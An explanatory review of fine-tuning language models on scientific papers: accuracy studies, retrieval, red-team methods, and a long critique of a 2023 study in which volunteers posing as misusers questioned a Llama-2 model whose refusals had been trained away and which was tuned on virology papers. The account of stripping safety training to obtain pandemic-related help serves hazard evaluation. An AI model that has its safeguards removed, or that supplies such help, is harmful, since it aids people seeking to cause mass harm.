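# Fine-tuning language models on open scientific literature: accuracy, expert checking and added hazard

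## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on scientific papers and test it for hazard?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. When the data are scientific papers, the aim is usually a model that answers technical questions better than a general-purpose model of the same size and runs on the user's own machines. Hospitals and research groups do this for ordinary reasons, but anyone else can do it too, because the papers and the weights of many models are public. To judge whether such a model is hazardous, testers need to find out whether it will answer, whether its answers are right, and whether a person could use them to do anything that a good library did not already allow.

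### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the objective in these terms: predict the next token from the ones before it. Written out, for a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, training lowers the quantity

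L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

That formula doesn't measure whether a statement is true. A model can lower L by learning facts, because facts help it predict text, but it can also do so by learning vocabulary, tone and the usual structure of a methods section.

Pretraining is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers follow pretraining with post-training, in which they train the model on example answers and reward the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly at this stage.

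Fine-tuning further adjusts a trained model's weights, using a small fraction of the computation that the original training took. In continued pretraining, the objective is still L and only the text is new, usually running prose such as papers. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Gururangan and colleagues trained an early model, RoBERTa, for a single further pass over 2.68 million biomedical papers, and that it then did better on biomedical tasks than the original.

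It is less obvious what the model gains from such a pass, and in what order. *MedLLM* (2026) describes training a very small model, with about 0.1 billion weights, on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text. Its perplexity on such text fell by about half. Perplexity is the exponential of L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The model's average score on three sets of exam-style questions rose only from 29.9% to 30.0%. It had learned to write like a medical text, but with almost no improvement in medical knowledge as measured by those questions.

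That model is far smaller than anything people would rely on, and larger ones do learn facts. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight models of up to 8 billion weights on 7.3 million German medical documents and tested each at 18 points during training. Another AI model compared their free-text answers with those of the original models. By that measure, the models had made 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. For part of the training, then, the models sounded more expert than they were. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and Doll and colleagues treat the gap as a consistent tendency rather than a precise ratio.

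Fine-tuning can also use question-and-answer pairs instead of running text. Muneeb and Ascher (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature*, built a model this way to advise on 32 programs that estimate a person's genetic risk of disease. They used Google's Gemini to write over 28,000 pairs from manuals, websites, code and papers. Despite the title, only 7.6% of the pairs came from research articles. Models described as "trained on the literature" can have quite different training data, so it is worth checking each time.

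### Handing the model the papers instead

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search program finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match a question and places them before it, so the model can use them when it answers. The operator can update the collection overnight, and a reader can check the cited passage. Fine-tuning stores what the model learns from a paper as small changes to many weights, mixed with everything else it has learned, so there is no passage for a reader to check.

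Retrieval is sometimes the safer route to a correct answer, but the search has to find the right passage and the model has to use it. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the top five passages from collections that included 16.2 million biomedical abstracts. The scores usually moved by only a point or two, and some fell. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts assess the retrieved passages. Of the top 16 passages, 21.8% were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. With these passages, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave fully factual responses 62% of the time, against 68% without them. Better searching and filtering recovered some of the loss, though the two strongest of nine models did no better than they did without retrieval.

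Fine-tuned models have a different weakness, which is poor coverage of topics outside their training data. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* includes a fine-tuned system that ranked the correct diagnosis first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training set, and in 7.0% when it was not. A retrieval system reached 13.8% on those unfamiliar diseases. Fine-tuning and retrieval can also be combined. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* reports that four medically fine-tuned models rose from 67% to 75% on average when they could also search and reason in several steps. A single round of ordinary web retrieval gave them no significant gain.

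### What is open, and who trains on it

The open literature, meaning scientific papers and data that anyone can lawfully read, is large and growing. According to the *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, 44% of the 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025 were free to read in their final form on the day of publication. STM's *Methodology & Notes* explains that the right to reuse an article depends on its licence, and warns that some free papers carry limited or unclear rights. The catalogue entry for PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, is titled *PubMed Central Open Access Subset (PMC OA)* and separates the articles whose licences allow text mining from the many still under ordinary copyright. A hospital has to follow these limits, but they would not stop someone planning a crime.

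Most people who fine-tune models on scientific papers have ordinary uses in mind. A clinic may need a model that handles German medical terms, runs on modest hardware and keeps patient records off other companies' servers. A bioinformatician may want to know which input format a program accepts. These models can perform respectably and still be unreliable. Muneeb and Ascher tested their small, local risk-score assistant on 176 questions and found 61.9% of its answers correct, 11.4% partly correct and 26.7% wrong. That was about level with Gemini, a large general model with no special training, which got 61.4% correct, but below Anthropic's Claude, another large general model, at 71.6%.

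All this depends on open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, but that training happens on the company's servers, where the company can monitor it and refuse to run it. Developers cannot do this once a model has been downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall released weights, that users can more easily remove the safeguards, and that misuse is harder to trace. They estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

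### What a red-team test measures

In a red-team test, people act as misusers to find out what harmful help a model would give. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by Microsoft staff, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on a whole product, which a fixed set of benchmark questions does not do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope of such tests, their structure, or the criteria for assessing them.

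Hazard tests most often go wrong in their criteria. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 technical questions, and it answers 80 and declines 20. These counts measure the model's willingness to answer, so they don't establish that the 80 answers are dangerous or that the 20 refusals are safe. Some of the 80 answers may be wrong. The model declined the other 20 because post-training taught it to refuse certain subjects, whether or not it could have answered correctly. If a later user removes the refusals, the original counts don't show what the altered copy can do.

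Accuracy therefore needs to be measured separately, which requires a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that any red-team success rate depends on a human or automatic judge, who is often a poor stand-in for the standard that matters, and that equating refusal with safety is doubtful. In technical subjects, the natural judge is an expert grader, a specialist who decides whether an answer is correct and complete. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that red teaming needs domain expertise to cover the wide range of harms an AI system might cause. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that even an automated tool cannot start on a new field until specialists supply the first examples and principles.

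A correct answer may still be useless because it repeats the first result of a web search or requires skills and equipment the reader lacks. Usefulness depends on the person as well as the model. The direct way to measure it is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only other sources, usually the internet.

A model's answers can be much less useful than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step recipe right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole recipe is right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A grader who marks each step separately will rate the model as excellent, but a beginner who follows the recipe exactly will fail about four times in ten. An experienced cook will notice most of the errors and fail far less often. The usefulness of the same answers therefore depends on who uses them, and the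 people best able to correct the errors are also those who needed the answers least.

### How a technical answer misleads

Misleading technical content is a plausible answer that is false, invented or incomplete in a way that would make the work fail. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse by improving the style. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, Prasath S and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-2-7B on questions about a software library. The tuned model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, and used more of the library's technical terms. About 18% were wrong. That rate may not carry over to newer models, since Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, but non-specialists rely on length and jargon when they judge an answer.

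The errors take several forms, and they are not equally easy to catch.

- An invented reference. A model explains why bread browns in the oven and cites a 1998 article in a real journal of food science. No such article exists, although the explanation may be perfectly good. When Kim and colleagues checked a sample of references that the models had supplied from their weights and not from the retrieved passages, they could not verify that 13.3% of GPT-4o's existed, or 77.2% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

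- A wrong value. The cake recipe gives 280 °C where it should give 180 °C. One digit is off and the prose around it is flawless. A reader with a second recipe can find the mistake in a minute, provided it occurs to them to look.

- A missing step. Instructions for custard list the eggs, the sugar and the hot milk, and never mention that the milk must go in slowly. Every sentence is true, and the result is sweet scrambled egg. Checking the sentences one by one will not reveal the fault, since the fault is a sentence that is not there. Kim and colleagues handled this by scoring completeness apart from factuality, against a list of 1,924 statements that an adequate set of answers had to contain.

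- Sound general advice that fails in the case at hand. Six minutes in boiling water makes a good soft egg at sea level. In a town at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, and the same egg comes out half raw. The advice would pass in any textbook, so the grader has to know the circumstances as well as the subject.

Real answers mix these. In Muneeb and Ascher's bioinformatics tests, models confused two programs with nearly identical names, gave vague commands, handled multi-step procedures poorly and sometimes provided poor links to sources.

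Hallucination, the common word for model errors, covers only some of the errors on this list. It means a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls these plausible falsehoods and gives the example of three well-known chatbots that each supplied a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The custard recipe contains no hallucinations by this definition, so a study that counts only hallucinations can report no errors in instructions that do not work.

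The main questions are whether training on scientific papers removes a model's errors and whether it adds marginal hazard, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with the literature, search engines and existing models. A 2023 study of a model tuned on virology papers raised both questions. Accuracy and hazard need not rise together. A model could become far more accurate and add no hazard if it had only learned to repeat what a competent search would have found. It could also stay unreliable and still help a person who knew enough to discard its wrong answers.

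## What did the 2023 study of a model tuned on virology papers find?

In late October 2023 Gopal and colleagues, several of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, released a preprint about the danger of publishing language models' weights. They asked volunteers to play people with hostile intentions and recorded an open-weight model's answers. They had also trained that model further on virology papers, expecting it to become more informative, but as far as they could tell it didn't. The debate that followed was mostly about the volunteers, but the training result bears more directly on whether tuning a model on open literature adds anything.

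*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller exercise from earlier in 2023, in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training put similar questions to several chatbots. The organisers concluded that such models would widen access to dangerous knowledge, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. Gopal and colleagues' study had more participants and more formal scoring, but it also lacked an internet-only group.

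### How the study worked

The model was Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and had trained to refuse harmful requests. Participants used two versions. One was Meta's original. The other had already been trained to stop refusing before Gopal and colleagues briefly trained it further on public virology papers.

Seventeen people with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology were asked to seek information about a historical pandemic virus while making it obvious that they meant harm. They spent one to three hours putting their questions to both versions side by side, using whichever answer seemed more helpful to decide what to ask next. They could also search the web for papers and other material that the models couldn't supply.

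The researchers scored the sessions by comparing each participant's chat log with a checklist of what a person would have to know, which they had compiled privately from published sources. They have not published the checklist, and they left the detailed logs out of the paper, though readers with a legitimate interest may ask to see more of them. This seems reasonable given the subject, but it means outsiders can't check the scoring or learn how many items were on the list.

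This design could show whether a person with two models and a web browser gets everything on the list within an afternoon, but not which of the three was responsible. Each participant used both versions of the model in the same sitting, so no group had only the virology-trained model or only the web.

### What the participants obtained

No participant obtained sufficient information, though one came very close. The paper's abstract instead emphasizes that the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information. The shortfall is reassuring only to the extent that participants couldn't have supplied the rest themselves, and a checklist of what the model supplied can't show whether they could.

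Zero successes among seventeen participants is compatible with roughly one person in six succeeding under the same conditions, or with nobody ever succeeding, so it doesn't show that success was very unlikely. If each participant had an independent chance p of getting everything, the probability that all seventeen would fail is (1 − p)¹⁷, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 16%.

The study's findings about false answers have held up best. The models' technical statements and citations were unreliable, and participants lost considerable time to errors and nonexistent references. Gopal and colleagues compared this with an "expert" run, in which a person who already knew the subject ignored the false material. They published no figure for the time lost, so readers cannot tell whether the errors were a nuisance or a serious obstacle. They considered the errors a temporary flaw that better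 models would not have.

The study's firmest finding is that Meta's version typically declined the requests and the altered version did not, which shows that a developer's safety training may not survive once other people have the weights. In a personal post, *Public Weights?* (2023), a colleague at SecureBio who had not worked on the paper thought it made this point well, but complained that it was unclear whether its main message was that others can easily undo a released model's safeguards or that models of the day, once altered, already gave real help towards causing a pandemic. The researchers could have shown that an altered model will answer by asking it some questions themselves. Using seventeen volunteers and a checklist makes sense only for the claim about real help, which requires a comparison the study didn't include.

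### The training that made no difference

The virology training did not appreciably increase the model's accuracy or capability. Readers of the first version of the preprint could not have known this. They read that the researchers had trained the model on virology papers, and some naturally concluded that the training was responsible for what participants had found. Critics on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the argument took place, pointed out that this conclusion weakened the paper's case, because if a model has to be trained on the published literature before it becomes informative, the obvious source of the danger is the literature.

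Gopal and colleagues posted a revision on 1 November, days after the original, stating that the extra training did not appear to have changed the model's overall performance. A co-author confirmed this on LessWrong and called the result surprising, since the team had expected the training to substantially improve the information the model could retrieve. They had tried it because they thought a determined adversary would do the same, and would rather have a model digest hundreds of papers than read them. The co-author was puzzled that so many readers found this far-fetched.

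The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticized the late addition of this result in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the evidence behind proposals to restrict open-weight models. The writer objected that the revision had added a convenient fact without an experiment to support it, and asked how the researchers knew it when the paper did not compare the altered model with and without the virology training.

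The co-author gave part of an answer in a forum comment, writing that the team had compared how much of the checklist material the trained model produced with how much Meta's original version produced when they got it to answer despite its refusals. The comment described this test in one sentence and gave no scores. The co-author said the explanation was not yet in the manuscript and would be added in a later round of edits.

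The new fact answered the complaint that the researchers had loaded the model with dangerous papers, but it also undercut their own expectation that an adversary would gain from doing so. Researchers seldom invent results that go against their predictions, so convenience is too simple an explanation. The better complaint is that nobody outside the team can tell how strong the result is.

### The missing control group

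Most of the criticism was that the study had no control group: volunteers given the same task and the same hours but no language model. Without one, there is no baseline for the scores of participants who used Llama-2. One critic on LessWrong predicted that people with an ordinary search engine would have done better than those with the model, because Llama-2 made so many mistakes. Another expected them to do badly. *Public Weights?* also includes a guess that a group without a model would do quite a bit worse, but it cites a prediction market, where people bet on the answer, that put the chance of that at only 17%. Informed people disagreed about the likely result, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

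They also disagreed about what the control group should have. The narrow comparison is between people with a search engine and people with a search engine plus the altered model. 1a3orn thought the model might make a noticeable difference there, at least to a beginner's first plans. But a real adversary can also read textbooks, take a course, pay a biologist, or ask an ordinary model to explain biology. 1a3orn expected the altered model to add very little to all of these, and even less once the person had learned the basics. A three-hour event can't test this wider comparison because participants don't have time to finish a textbook or a course. Even a well-run control group would therefore have understated what people can do without the model.

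A co-author commented that the team had discussed including a search-engine group beforehand and decided against it, but did not say why. The same co-author agreed that including one would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that current open-weight models increase the risk from non-experts. That left the paper with only its claims about ease and the future.

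Gopal and colleagues said that the model saves people the work of finding, combining and understanding scattered material, and that people attempt more when a task looks manageable. They never said that it held information unavailable elsewhere. The co-author compared a good model, unlike a search engine, to a cheap expert who will explain anything.

This is plausible. Testing a claim about understanding instead of access would change what the researchers measure, but they would still need the control group. If a model makes a subject easier to understand, people who have it should get further than people who don't, or get equally far in less time.

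*Propaganda or Science* imagines a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could publish the same argument about search engines, which also save people a long hunt through printed journals, but few readers would think it enough to justify a ban. The analogy shows that too many things make information easier to use for that alone to settle the matter, though the effect of language models could still be large.

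The co-author asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, why harmful biology should be the exception. The sceptics mostly didn't claim that it was. They answered that electric light and paper help everyone too, and that a general aid to research is a reason for alarm only if it helps attackers more than it helps everybody else. Some added that the hard part of causing harm is the practical work and equipment, so better explanations would remove only a small share of the difficulty. The two sides were closer on what models could do than the tone of the exchange suggests. They differed on whether a lack of explanation is what holds people back, which a study that scores chat logs can't test.

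*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) organises these complaints into a list of six things that an analysis of misuse should cover: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defending against new risks, and the assumptions behind the argument. It gives the study by Gopal and colleagues full credit for the first, partial credit for existing defences and none for the other four. Six of the seven studies under review were incomplete in some way, though the paper notes that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. The most important gap in the study by Gopal and colleagues is that it did not examine its assumptions about how models' abilities would develop, because its conclusion rested on those assumptions after the concession about current models.

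Based on that conclusion, Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release model weights, or fail to protect them, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold that their models help to cause, whoever carries it out. Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability. 1a3orn thought that this amounted to a ban on open-weight models. Whatever its merits, the proposal needs better evidence than one uncontrolled study conducted in a single afternoon.

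Later studies included the missing comparison group, people who had only the internet. Peppin and colleagues describe two such early trials in enough detail to assess. The trials had 45 and 100 participants, and neither found a significant difference between the groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also found no significant difference on their main outcome among 153 novices in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, reports that people with limited training could match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks when they had a model.

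### What the negative result can bear

*Propaganda or Science* takes the failed training, half in jest, as evidence that tuning on papers doesn't make a model more hazardous. Its argument is that if papers add nothing, a developer could leave virology out of the original training and release the model safely, because nobody could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning.

The study tested the case in which one would expect the smallest gain, because nobody had removed virology from Llama-2. If its original training already included much of what the papers contained, tuning on them would have added little. A model that had never been trained on virology would have far more to learn from the same papers, and the study doesn't show how much it would gain.

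The model also received very little training, so its failure is weak evidence about what much more training would do. Gopal and colleagues put the cost at about $20. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* estimates that training the whole Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, 300,000 times as much. Cost is a crude measure of learning, and fine-tuning is supposed to be cheap, but the German medical models that Doll and colleagues trained typically needed more than a billion tokens to make most of their gain.

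The study compared Meta's original model with a version that had been trained both to stop refusing requests and on virology papers. If the first kind of training made the answers slightly worse and the second made them slightly better, the two effects would cancel out and the researchers would see no change. To isolate the effect of the papers, they would need to test the model already trained to stop refusing, before and after training it on the papers. 1a3orn could not find this comparison in the study.

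Chance could also hide an improvement, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 60% chance of supplying each of 20 items on a checklist, it will score 12 on average, but two attempts by the same model will typically differ by about three items. If training raised the average to 14, a single comparison would probably not reveal it. Gopal and colleagues did not report how many comparisons they ran or how much the scores varied, so "no appreciable change" could mean no change or a moderate one they could not detect.

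The checklist may have missed some kinds of improvement. The co-author said the comparison was about how much relevant information each model revealed. A model that revealed the same items with half as many false statements would score the same, even though false statements had taken up so much of participants' time. Kim and colleagues scored completeness and factuality separately, but it is unclear from the published account of the virology training whether anyone did so here.

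The people who ran the study made all these judgements. According to the paper's contribution statement, one author devised the checklist and wrote the first draft, and three others processed the participants' logs. The paper doesn't mention outside graders, or graders who didn't know which model had produced an answer. Graders have to use judgement to decide whether a vague answer supplies an item, and even honest people tend to find the result they expect. The team expected an improvement, so any bias probably favoured finding one, which makes their failure to see one a little more believable.

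The result covers only one model from 2023, Llama-2, which was well behind the best closed models even when the study appeared. A weak model may fail to use information in its training text that a stronger one would use. Later hazard tests of fine-tuned models used much more capable ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio, an outside assessor, generally placed a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b above an untuned DeepSeek R1-0528 and below OpenAI's o3.

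## Does further training on scientific papers make a model more accurate?

Further training on scientific papers sometimes makes a model more accurate, but usually by less than the tuned model's way of answering suggests. Gopal and colleagues' evidence came from one 2023 model and about $20 worth of training. Researchers in medicine and bioinformatics have since compared many tuned models with the originals. Some tuned models improved a good deal on questions resembling their training data, many improved little or not at all, and a few got worse.

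An early warning came from Galactica, a model that Meta had trained on scientific text from the start. Meta opened a public demonstration of it on 15 November 2022, and it had learned from 48 million texts, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. The accompanying paper, *Galactica* (2022), reported that the largest version, with 120 billion weights, solved 20.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. It also scored 68.2% on a test of technical equations, where GPT-3 scored 49.0%.

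Meta closed the Galactica demonstration after three days. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, attribute this to the model's strong tendency to hallucinate and its disappointing performance. A member of the eight-person team conceded, in a statement that Willison (2023) reprinted, that they had released a base model (one without post-training) "without checks". They had relied on four disclaimers about hallucinations.

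Galactica scored well, but its free-text answers evidently weren't reliable. Its scores also can't show how much the scientific papers contributed, because the models it was compared with differed in size and design as well as training data. Measuring that contribution requires comparing the same model before and after training on the papers.

### Medical models against their originals

Jeong (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. Developers had made the medical models by continuing the pretraining on public biomedical text. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model beat its original in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and did significantly worse in 56.7%. Lipton and Oberst (2024), in *Medical Adaptation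 of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, a shorter version of the same study, reported on seven models and exam-style questions, where the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

These percentages count wins and losses regardless of size, so they don't show how much worse the losing models performed. Still, they fall far short of what the models' developers had typically claimed. In their survey of the field, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often test one method in isolation, on benchmarks and settings they chose themselves, which makes the size of any gain hard to judge. Jeong suggests that the gains are missing because the best general models may already have strong medical knowledge.

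In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) tested models on a task that training on papers should have helped with. The models read abstracts of clinical trials and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each abstract reported what the accepted standards require, such as the number of participants in each group. Experts had already marked the same abstracts. All three biomedical models (BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM) did worse than their general counterparts. The best result, 85%, came from a general model, Mixtral-8x22B. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because "no" was the right answer to 70% of the questions in one of the two collections.

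Laï-king and Paroubek suggest that the task needs little biomedical knowledge. The answer is usually in the abstract, and general models are already good at finding things in a text. That would explain why the biomedical models did no better than the general ones, but not why they did worse. Laï-king and Paroubek call the result surprising because the biomedical models had trained on very similar articles.

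A comparison table in *MedLLM* includes another model trained on real papers, PMC-LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights and was further pretrained on 4.8 million articles. After practice on similar questions, it answered 72.9% correctly when each question came with the relevant research abstract. On two four-option exams without any supporting text, it scored 26.6% and 25.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The table doesn't include an untuned version of the same model, so it can't show how much the papers affected these scores.

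### Why the expert manner comes first

Most studies test a model only before and after training, but Doll and colleagues also tested their eight German medical models at checkpoints during it. The models came from two generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. The researchers trained them on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text from the web, much of which was not research literature. At each checkpoint, they blended the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

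Their preference score came from 216 free-text prompts, on which an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) chose between a checkpoint's answers and those of the untrained original. To compare how fast this score and multiple-choice accuracy rose, they fitted each with the curve

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where x is the number of tokens read, y₀ the starting score, A the level at which the score flattens out, and τ a constant that sets the speed. The score has made 90% of its gain when e^(−x/τ) has fallen to 0.1, which happens at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. These curves gave the medians of 1.7 billion tokens for preference and 3.5 billion for accuracy.

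The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks from the round numbers. In two of the eight models, accuracy changed too little for the curve to fit, so Doll and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Preference settled before accuracy in five of the other six. A standard test gave p = 0.06, which means chance would produce a difference at least this lopsided about 6% of the time if the two scores rose at the same speed. The usual threshold is 5%. The 95% interval for the typical difference ran from −0.3 to 3.9 billion tokens, which includes zero.

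Two other measurements support the same conclusion, though. The researchers counted which words the models used, without using the judge, and found that 90% of the shift in vocabulary had happened after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. They also had the judge rate separate qualities of each answer. Ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality ratings kept improving to the end of training and tracked the multiple-choice scores. The judge's medical knowledge limits how accurate the factuality ratings can be, but the multiple-choice scores don't depend on the judge.

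The most likely reason a model would learn style before facts is frequency. The stock phrases of a clinical report appear on almost every page, so almost every training step adjusts the weights towards them. The safe dose of one particular drug may appear in only a handful of the 7.3 million documents, worded differently each time. A model can also use the tone of a medical text in all 216 answers, while a fact about one drug improves only the answers that concern that drug. A judge who compares the answers will therefore notice the new style long before they contain much new knowledge.

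A model whose owner stops training early may then sound more knowledgeable than it is. Doll and colleagues give this warning, and their third test supports it. They scored each model on 180 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals, and these were the two with the clearest multiple-choice gains. Three of the four newer models scored lower than their originals. Most of the conversations were machine translations and all the scores were low, so these results are a rough indication. No medical expert graded any of the models' answers.

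Some of the gains were real. The 7-billion-weight model from the older generation improved on all three tests. Its preference score against a model from the same family, with twice as many weights but without the further training, rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would be parity. Doll and colleagues warn that part of this result is due to the larger model not having been trained on the extra German medical text.

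### How perplexity can fall while accuracy stands still

Further training halved the very small *MedLLM* model's perplexity on medical text, but its average score on three sets of questions stayed at about 30%. Guessing would score about 28%, since two of the sets offer four options and the third offers three. The model had little medical knowledge both before and after the training.

Perplexity can improve without accuracy improving. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss over all tokens, and a drug's name counts no more in that average than the word "the". Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tokens in a medical text carry facts that an exam might test. Halving perplexity requires L to fall by ln 2, about 0.69. Training can achieve this by lowering the loss on the other 980 tokens by about 0.71 each, without improving the 20 at all.

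If a second model learns all 20 facts and nothing else, its probability for each of those tokens rises from one in four to nearly one. The loss on each of those tokens falls by about ln 4, or 1.39, but L, the average over the whole text, falls by only 0.028, and perplexity by less than 3%. This model would pass the exam, while the first would fail it despite a much larger fall in perplexity.

Multiple-choice scores depend only on how a model ranks the options. Further training can therefore raise the probability a model assigns to all four answers, because they are all written in medical language, while the same wrong answer stays ranked first.

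The same study also tested whether training on medical text helped once the model had been trained on each set of exam questions. Across four sets, the average score was 36.2% without the medical text and 37.0% with it. Scores rose from 55.0% to 57.9% on questions that came with a research abstract, and fell from 31.1% to 29.7% on a broad test of medical subjects. The paper's interpretation is that a very small model was reallocating its limited capacity. The medical text was again web writing, chosen for its similarity to exam and research questions.

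### When the score measures resemblance

Muneeb and Ascher report what looks like the largest improvement. They scored their tuned models with, among other measures, BLEU-4, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, the best model they tuned for their assistant on genetic risk-score programs, rose from 0.05 to 0.87. That is a rise of 0.82, to about 17 times the original score, though they describe it in their abstract as an improvement of 82%.

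The model's BLEU-4 score is very weak evidence of its accuracy. Google's Gemini wrote both the training answers and the reference answers, so a model could score well by learning to write as Gemini does about these 32 programs. The model learned this so thoroughly that 41 of its 100 test answers matched the reference word for word. Its score fell from 0.49 to 0.34 on another automatic measure, which assesses whether one text logically follows from another. Two other models trained on the same material reached only 0.13 and 0.08 on BLEU-4, so the choice of starting model mattered a great deal.

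The 176 questions that people graded are a better guide, because their answers came from a comparison table that other researchers had published. On these, the tuned model scored about the same as Gemini, which is respectable for a model small enough to run locally. But Muneeb and Ascher did not report testing Qwen2.5-7B on them before tuning, so the training's effect on accuracy is unknown.

Their second assistant, BioStarsGPT, was trained on about 144,000 question-and-answer pairs that Gemini had drawn from a bioinformatics forum. The paper reports 59% "conceptual accuracy" on 142 questions, again with Gemini as the judge. That 59% consists of answers Gemini considered sound in concept but in need of technical correction. It rated the other 41% incorrect or irrelevant. People separately checked 15 answers and found six accurate, seven partly accurate and one wrong; they could not verify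 the last. Many forum posts are short or unfinished, and the model's answers often were too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A model that improves on questions like those in its training set may not improve on others. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, using more than 100 models that answered questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. The researchers withheld some diseases, species and molecular networks from training, so that each model faced both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

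Repeated training on the same worked answers kept raising scores on familiar problems long after scores on unfamiliar ones had stopped improving. Adding new examples was safer than repeating old ones. In the DNA task, a model with 1.7 billion weights went from about 68% to 90% on familiar problems over 16 passes through the data. On unfamiliar problems, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and was back at 68% after 32. In the RNA task, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell roughly 18 points from its peak.

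The rare-disease system that did so badly on diseases outside its training set has the same weakness. Muneeb and Ascher's risk-score assistant has it too. It could describe individual programs but struggled to compare them, because its training pairs contained no comparisons.

Fesser and colleagues also give the most encouraging evidence for continued pretraining. Some of their models were trained on general biological text before they were trained on any worked answers. These models did better at almost every later stage, with the largest gains on unfamiliar problems and in the smaller model. The researchers suggest that a model already trained on the language of biology doesn't have to learn it at the same time as the task. If they are right, the benefit appears after later training, and a test straight after pretraining could miss much of it. The study scored only final answers, some of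 which the models may have reached by a shortcut.

### Training on a paper or placing it in the prompt

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) compares training two models on new abstracts with giving them the abstracts in the prompt. The abstracts came from papers that appeared after the models' original training had ended, and the main experiment used computer science papers. GPT-4o turned each abstract into short claims, and doctoral students who checked the claims found that 90.2% strictly followed the rules set for them. A claim counted as learned only if the model had been unsure of it beforehand and was both correct and confident afterwards.

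In one task, the model was given the title of a new paper and had to state one of the paper's findings. The table below gives the results for two versions of each model. One was trained on the abstracts once and then on questions about other new papers, and the other had the correct abstract in its prompt.

| Model | Correct after training | Correct with abstract in prompt | Confidently wrong after training | Confidently wrong with abstract in prompt |
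|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 84.4% | 38.2% | 8.4% |
| OLMo2-32B | 67.7% | 79.3% | 32.3% | 9.9% |

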